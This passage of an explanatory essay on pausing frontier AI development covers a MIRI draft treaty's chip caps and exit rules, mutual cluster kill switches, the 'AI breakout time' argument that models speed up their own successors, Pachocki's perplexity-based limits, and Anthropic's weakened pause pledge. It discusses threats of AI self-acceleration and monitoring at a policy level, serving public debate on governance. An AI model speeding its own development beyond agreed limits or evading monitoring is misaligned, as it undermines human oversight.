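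The MIRI draft deals with this through its rules on production and withdrawal. The Council could cap the number of chips made each year so that nobody could stockpile them. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find a precedent for such a strict exit rule. The rule would work against a small state under pressure from everyone else, but a superpower that had decided to race would have little reason to disarm first. Scher and colleagues also suggest that nervous parties could install switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. A false alarm or a hacker could then destroy a large part of a country's computing power.

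Starting the halt later would also make its end more dangerous. The essay *AI breakout time* argues that existing models already speed up the development of their successors, so the last stage of progress toward a dangerous capability takes less time than the stage before it. If governments freeze AI at a higher level of capability, a violator has less left to develop and better tools for developing it. A ten-year halt is therefore worth more if it starts when models are weaker, although fewer people will see a need for it then.

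### Whether companies could go first

Companies could set limits without waiting for a treaty. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to Business Standard, he warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it would apply.

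Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better prediction. Unlike a cap on operations, a perplexity limit would not weaken as algorithms became more efficient, because it applies to the result of training. Developers can also predict perplexity fairly well from smaller runs, so they could stop before crossing the limit. But the score depends on the test text, and later training can make a model much better at using tools or breaking into networks without improving its perplexity. Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements", acknowledging that perplexity alone would not be enough.

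The case for starting with companies is that only a few would need to agree, and they could test the measurements and audits that governments might later adopt. But their commitment could be weak. Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, then loosened the promise in 2026 so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of the temptation to cheat: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

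Rivals abroad would not be bound at all. *The problem with slowing down AI*, a September Associated Press report carried by The Times of Israel, listed foreign competition and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a company-led slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed international agreements that begin with bans on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and move on to shared testing before release. He thought a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder to agree on, but argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up relatively little.

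If American companies stopped at a common limit and Chinese companies did not, the estimate by Scher and colleagues suggests that the first Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It might take longer, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy from. That could be enough time to finish a particular safety test or repair a monitoring system. To hold the limit for years, the American companies would need Beijing's agreement, which they cannot negotiate themselves.
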